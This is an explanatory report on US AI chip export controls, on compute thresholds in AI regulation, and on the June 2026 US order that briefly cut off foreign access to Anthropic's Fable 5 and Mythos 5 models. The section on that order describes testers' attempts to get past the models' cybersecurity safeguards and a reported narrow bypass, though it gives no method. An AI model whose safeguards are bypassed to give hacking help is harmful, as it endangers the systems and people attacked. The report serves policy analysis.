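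After the November vote, the full Parliament still had to approve the committee's position, and talks could not begin until the member states had agreed a complete mandate, including how much money the EU will have. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists a debate on that budget at Parliament's late-November session.

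## AI chips and computing power: controls by performance and ownership

The European Union dropped its civilian-only rule so that it could fund military research. The United States had stopped relying on the civilian-military distinction for advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from a foreign army. AI chips do enormous numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model, and a video app and a weapons laboratory may use the same ones. American licensing has since depended mainly on a chip's speed, its destination and, increasingly, where the company that uses it has its headquarters.

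### Why officials stopped relying on the buyer's purpose

Before 2022, American officials mostly restricted chip sales to particular Chinese organisations. In 2015, for example, they put four of these organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers they believed were used for nuclear weapons work. A company not on the list could usually buy the chips it wanted unless the seller knew of a forbidden use.

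BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that this approach no longer worked because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing the barriers separating its civilian research and companies from its armed forces and arms industry. BIS made the point most directly about Americans who help Chinese factories make chips. Earlier rules generally applied to them only if they knew their work contributed to a weapon, which fusion made harder to know. The new rules required them to have a licence for work on the most advanced chips "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined". *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gave the same reason for the whole package.

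BIS required a licence for every shipment to China of finished chips above a performance limit, with a presumption of refusal. It listed the uses it feared, including nuclear weapons design, missile simulation, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also acknowledged that chips serve health care, transport and communications, but it gave civilian buyers such as Chinese hospital groups no better terms than anyone else.

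Ownership mattered in one case, the licensing of equipment for chip factories in China. Officials judged applications case by case if the factory belonged to a company from the United States or a friendly country, but applied a presumption of refusal if it was Chinese-owned. The new licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in California could keep working with chip technology that her employer could not send to Shanghai.

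There was good evidence that naming individual buyers had failed. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records. Nearly all were American designs, and the military had bought them through intermediaries. The records don't show that most Chinese chip buyers work for the military, and the policy of fusion may go further on paper than in practice. But BIS could not reliably tell which buyers worked for the military, so it accepted blocking many harmless sales.

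Critics of the controls object first to the cost, because chip companies fund research from sales and China was one of their largest markets. BIS shared this worry to some extent. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that officials had focused on a few cutting-edge technologies to avoid undercutting American leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

The argument that selling chips to China preserves leverage comes mainly from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Chinese programmers who use Nvidia chips come to depend on its software, whereas a ban hands the Chinese market to local rivals such as Huawei. A government can also threaten to cut off a customer only while sales continue. The argument is stronger for chips that China can nearly match, because selling them takes customers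 from Huawei and adds little to what the Chinese army could get anyway. It is weaker for the best chips, which give China computing power it has no other way to obtain.

Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the trade. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says that some of those chips may have reached China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company under suspicion from American officials.

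Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is no reason to go back to asking buyers about their purpose, because a buyer willing to smuggle chips would also lie on a form. It may, however, make a limit based on chip speed harder to enforce than it looks.

### A score for each chip

The 2022 rule gave each chip a score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). The score is how many trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length keeps the score from depending on which length the maker advertises.

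Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until 2022, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

On 8-bit numbers it does 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. The limit was 4,800, so the A100 was just above it. The H20, a chip that Nvidia later designed for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

That is less than half the limit.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. It also made the rule easy for Nvidia to avoid. The company reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing speed unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800.

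| Chip | Score (TPP) | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free in 2022, licence needed from 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Free in 2022, licence needed from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free in 2023, licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Licence needed from 2023, judged case by case from January 2026 |

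The H800 scored more than three times the limit but was legal to sell. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of them to train DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the R1 system that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

By then BIS had closed this gap. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains that the October 2023 rules kept the licence requirement for the whole of China. The rules also dropped link speed as a condition and added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a customer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones, each scoring below 4,800. A second, lighter set of controls began at a score of 2,400 for most chips of this kind.

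Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, about 1% below the lower threshold. This time Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed and kept the fast links and memory. The H20 is therefore poor at training a large model but good at running one, because a chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. The formula did not include memory. Running models also became more important in these years, as developers found that a model gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer. Like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, the score measured one thing well, but engineers found ways around it.

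The government had used is-informed letters to restrict earlier chips in 2022, and in April 2025 it used one to tell Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, an arrangement that several trade lawyers thought illegal. Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it.

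In December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's score is almost seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, have the chips tested in the United States, and ensure that buyers screened their own customers.

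That last condition relies on the kind of promise that officials had called unreliable in 2022. Military-civil fusion had continued since then, but the administration had come to give more weight to revenue and leverage. A government can easily move a performance limit when its priorities change.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Limits on sales to China do little if the chips can go to a third country first. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the world would get a quota. The standard national quota up to 2027 was a combined performance score of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 or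 H200 chips, which have the same score.

The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Weights are the product of training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the chips used to train it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as published information generally is. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, because officials saw no point in restricting them when a better model was free to download.

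The exemption let a company avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which would give every foreign army access to them. The rule depended on companies having commercial reasons not to publish.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, particularly those in the middle group. Most of the obligations were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. They stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this left exporters unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights. By then, a separate directive of June 2026 had already applied export controls to AI models.

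### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies also had a legal way to use chips they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore rent the most advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China.

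The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Its origin is unusual, since BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. An exporter or data centre has to work through several questions:

1. **Is the item an advanced chip, or a computer that contains one?** The rule uses the existing performance-based entries on the control list, so the score still matters. It covers foreign-made equipment with even a small amount of controlled American content.
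2. **Who will use the computing power?** The rule applies if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China.
3. **How much will they use?** The amount is "significant" if it exceeds a combined score of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work together as a single system.
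4. **Does the exporter know?** In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects sellers and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.
5. **Has the use changed?** If a data centre starts serving such customers years after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

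Officials will decide applications case by case.

A combined score of 12 million is equivalent to 758 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. They would need roughly four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a little over a year to reach 10^25, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a business on AI or train a modest model, but not to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time.

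A customer could also try renting 700 chips from each of several operators. The provision on linked data centres covers sites that share work over a network, but unconnected sites might each stay below the limit. Splitting one training run between them would be slow and difficult, but the customer could still use them to run separate experiments or copies of a finished model.

The ownership test is easier to apply than a test of purpose, because company registers and annual reports usually show where a parent company has its headquarters. It also stops a Chinese group from renting computing power through a subsidiary in Dublin. But it treats a Shanghai supermarket chain the same as a missile designer, and it may miss a front company that hides its real owner. A company can also move its headquarters, as the founders of the Chinese AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when they moved it to Singapore.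 The same engineers may then be doing the same work for a company the test no longer covers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan says must happen monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence, while a German competitor there needs one. The exemption has a security reason, because the US government has more power over American companies and can more easily punish them for a false report, but it also gives those companies a considerable commercial advantage.

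BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design falls outside the limits. A factory presumes that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless it can show otherwise, and designers from countries subject to a licence requirement now have fewer ways to rebut this. Because the factory often cannot tell who will finally use a chip, the rule again uses the location of the designer's headquarters as a proxy.

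### Recommendation systems and the return of a civilian use

The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shopping site displays or which video plays next. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

This exemption restores a civilian category, though a narrower one than before 2022. A Chinese company still cannot qualify just by being a civilian business, because the exemption covers only one kind of work. A company that runs a shopping site, for example, would need a licence to use the same chips for a large customer-service chatbot. The exemption therefore depends on use, while the rest of the rule depends on ownership, and officials again have to rely on what the customer says the chips are for.

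Recommendation systems may not be harmless either. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that the Chinese government could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. BIS may mean only that recommendation systems do not help to design weapons. Even that claim is open to some doubt, because software that ranks videos by how likely a viewer is to watch them has much in common with software that ranks people by how likely they are to be worth investigating.

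The simplest way the operator of a data centre could check the exemption is through a contract in which the customer promises to run only what the exemption covers and gives the operator a right to audit. That would deter a large company with a reputation to lose, but the operator earns money from the customer and so has little reason to audit thoroughly.

A better check would rely on records of power use and network traffic, which the operator can collect without reading the customer's data. These records would distinguish traditional recommendation systems from language model training fairly well. Traditional recommendation systems look up entries in huge tables of users and products to answer many small requests, and the number of requests varies with the time of day. Training a language model keeps thousands of chips busy with dense arithmetic for weeks, with heavy traffic between them.

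They will show it less clearly as companies build recommendation systems out of the same components as language models, which they have already begun to do. Meta described one in 2024 with 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. A customer could also run recommendations during the day and train something else at night, so a daytime inspection would reveal little. The most reliable arrangement would be to run exempt work on its own machines, limit the connections between those machines, and have an outsider review the logs. Customers would resist this, as states resist arms inspections, because a recommendation system is often a company's most valuable secret.

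### Counting the operations in a training run

Chip limits are based on speed, measured in operations per second, while compute thresholds for AI models are based on the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes. Lawmakers adopted these thresholds because nobody can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model in advance, but a developer can estimate how much computing the training will need before training begins.

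The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report to the government above the same threshold.

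A common estimate of the total is six operations for each parameter for each piece of text the model reads. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

One of the most talked-about models of early 2025 was based on a training run at a third of the EU's computing threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

More evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and some took considerably fewer operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*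 (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the totals. McCandlish added that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26. The threshold may therefore still cover the most capable models, but it misses many that are nearly as capable.

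The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. Later developers could match it with this much:

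| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, developers would be able to match a model just above California's threshold with one below the EU's in about 15 months. At the slower rate, it would take a little over two years. These rates are averages and vary a lot between tasks and model sizes, but either would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years. The limit on rented chips has the same weakness. With a sixfold gain, 758 chips will do next year what takes about 4,500 today.

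Participants in the LessWrong discussion concluded that this makes arms control harder. Proposals for an international agreement on AI often depend on watching the largest data centres, and if strong models need less computing, a secret project can fit in a smaller building. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If a top model took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since cut that by two thirds, copying it still takes 10^26. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Performing 10^26 operations in three months would take more than 30,000 H100s, which are hard to hide now but will become easier to hide.

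The total computation used to train a model is also hard to define. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with a small fraction of the computation. Rule-makers have to decide whether the large model's operations should count towards the small one's total. A model can also do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer after training, and training thresholds don't count that extra computation.

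Measures that track a model's ability more closely also have problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss would reflect improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

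Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who made the case for thresholds in 2024, would use them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide what a developer must ultimately do. Regulators can apply such a filter with almost no effort before a model is trained, and an outsider can roughly check the result from the number of chips and the weeks they ran. It also spares the great majority of developers, whose models fall far below the threshold. The EU's rule works this way. A developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

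This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, since the second stage can release them. It does not help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody examines a model that the filter lets through. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after someone has noticed it. A first filter therefore needs a low threshold.

Anthropic has drawn that conclusion. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that the company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

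David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects that the line would burden much smaller companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that an Anthropic-written bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November, Sacks said that the leading models were about 100 times above 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakened that comparison, since some of the leading models were less than ten times above the line. But Sacks is right that the line will cover more companies over time, because cheaper chips will let more start-ups pass it with models that nobody would call advanced.

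California limits the burden by applying its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but it also means that a small company that trains a dangerous model has fewer duties. Lowering the computing-power threshold tenfold would help for only 15 months to two years, because methods improve tenfold in that time. Legislators would then have to lower it again and include still more companies.

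## Export controls on AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models by name, regardless of how much computing went into training them. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. The government had used export controls to keep AI hardware from foreign buyers, but never to take a commercial AI product off the market, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) points out. The order raised the question of whether laws written for goods and documents can cover a model that people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

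### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release.

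Officials then learned of a reported way around the safeguards on Fable's cybersecurity functions. They tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two of its models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

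Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was still testing the models, also lost access.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for part of this group. Organisations on a list attached to his letter could use Mythos 5, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

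The test for access had changed from nationality to employer. A Canadian engineer at a listed organisation could use Mythos 5, while a Canadian lawyer elsewhere could not use Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than they trusted the safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had first agreed to measures that included proactively finding and addressing security risks. Lutnick had also written on 26 June that the company would work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Axios had reported after the partial exemption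 that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns, so other developers learned little about what would make a restricted model acceptable.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass, which allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness.

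Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that no tester had discovered a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass. It aimed instead to make universal ones very hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop misuse. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

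The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most important part of this reply, because a Russian agency that can get the same help from another American model loses nothing when Fable goes offline. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the ability that worried him, and whether officials had tested them all against the same standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber abilities.

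Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. One researcher who reviewed the findings said the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, then shut it down within a day of a company's complaint.

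Others gave the government more credit. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern but might also have been misguided or disproportionate. He rejected the view, common in Europe at the time, that Washington had deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

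When the order was issued, Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that officials had singled the company out because of that dispute. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the speculation by celebrating the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government itself assesses the risks of leading models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

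The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was, but most of it came from Anthropic. The government may have known more than it could publish, but it could still have told Congress which ability crossed the line without explaining how to obtain it.

Kessler's testimony suggests that the letter also served as a warning to the rest of the industry. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Officials may or may not have intended the letter as a warning on 12 June, but they were using it as one by July.

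### How a rule about military intelligence reached a Canadian programmer

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations concerns military intelligence in certain countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The order even affected Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5.

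1. **The countries.** Section 744.22 restricts exports for military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Canada is not among them.
2. **The risk of diversion.** Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with one of those users. The buyer can be somewhere else. Officials might, for example, require a licence for a shipment to Dubai because they expect it to continue to Moscow.
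3. **The whole world.** Lutnick applied this reasoning to every destination. A shipment has a route that officials can examine, but anyone with an account on an online service can pass its answers to someone else.
4. **Every foreign person.** The letter covered anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, and it made no exception for allies.
5. **Use as export.** Lutnick treated access to a model as an export of it. On this reading, Anthropic exports Fable 5 to Canada whenever a programmer there sends it a question.

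The third step is the weakest. Just Security says officials normally use is-informed letters for dealings with specific parties, such as a Chinese chip buyer that may be helping a weapons programme. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every country and use. If officials can treat the entire world as a diversion risk, the list of countries in section 744.22 no longer limits them.

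The power over emerging technologies fits a worldwide restriction better because it does not depend on a foreign intelligence service, but an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The House members noted that the same section of the law requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging, and asked whether Lutnick had done either.

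Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He argued that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may hold for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the Commerce Department could skip the steps that Congress attached to emerging technologies. Lutnick in effect relied on the military-intelligence rule to act quickly and on the emerging-technology law to reach more broadly, and a court might well have refused to let him combine the two.

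### Whether a hosted model is "technology"

Export law covers goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information required to develop, produce or use an item, such as the instructions for making a missile engine. Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required for. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, so officials cannot have had today's AI models in mind when they wrote it.

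Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers whether the government was controlling the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic keeps its weights on its servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them directly, not customers who type questions into a website.

The models' answers are a more promising basis for the order. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that code might count as information for using a controlled hacking tool, and Anthropic would plainly have sent it abroad. This theory matches what officials said they feared, but it supports an order only against certain answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so it also cut off the legal documents that Legion's users wanted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*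 adds that Lutnick identified no controlled items that the answers would help to make.

The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and Rozenshtein thinks it would have to make that argument. The legal question then depends on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

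### Whether access is an export

For 17 years, BIS had told companies that using a program on someone else's computer is generally not an export. In its first opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company that only provides computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Such a company did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion added that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data on its network.

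The BIS opinion closest to the case of a chatbot is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who use a program online without downloading it. They send their data to a server in the United States, which returns the results. BIS found that this involved no export of software. The company that requested the opinion had asked about encryption products that it would need a licence to sell to some foreign governments. BIS replied that officials of those governments could use the same products on a server in the United States without a licence.

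These opinions allowed online software companies to grow without treating every foreign customer as an export, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). But each opinion is limited to one company's question about its own facts. In 2014 BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", even where no software moves. In 2009 it warned that a provider would still need a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons, because that rule covers services as well as exports.

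A language model also differs from the programs BIS was considering because it can explain something the customer didn't know, while an online spreadsheet returns the customer's own figures in a new form. This is probably the government's best argument, but like the theory about answers, it justifies requiring a licence for particular information, not for every conversation.

Commerce could also argue that access eventually gives away the model itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. A Harvard Law Review essay disputes the argument, citing BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The essay also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Although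 such reconstruction is possible, showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export.

The comparison helps a French engineer in California more than Legion's programmers in Canada, because sending object code across the border is an ordinary export. The programmers have to rely on the 2014 opinion, under which only the results have crossed the border.

On 12 January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for foreigners to use controlled items over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that this could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under present law export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security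 Act Passes House*, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use of advanced chips. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, where the new bill was in committee in March 2026.

Critics of the June letter ask why Congress would need the bill if BIS already had the power. The objection is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law.

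The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is better evidence, because it shows how the government handled remote access when it had time to write a regulation. To stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, the government required a licence for the chips in the data centre rather than declaring that renting is an export. The same rule removed the entry for model weights, Morrison Foerster reports, so the control list now has no entry for AI models. To restrict another model, officials would have to rely on the disputed reasoning of June or write a new rule.

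Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, its temporary category for items it has decided to control but not yet placed elsewhere on the list. BIS would publish an entry there describing the abilities that concern it, so every developer would know the limit in advance. This would replace a private order with list-based control, and officials would have to describe a dangerous ability precisely enough for a company to test for it.

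Legion took these questions to court in Washington, suing the government on 23 June. It called the harm "existential" and asked the judge to vacate the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. The case would have been hard to win because the act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of government agencies.

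Legion regained access to Fable 5 because Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, not because it had won in court. Judges usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. A plaintiff could cite Kessler's remark about "tools at our disposal" to argue that it might. But Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended without a lasting precedent after the government changed its rules, and the same could easily happen here now that the order has been withdrawn.

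### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API).

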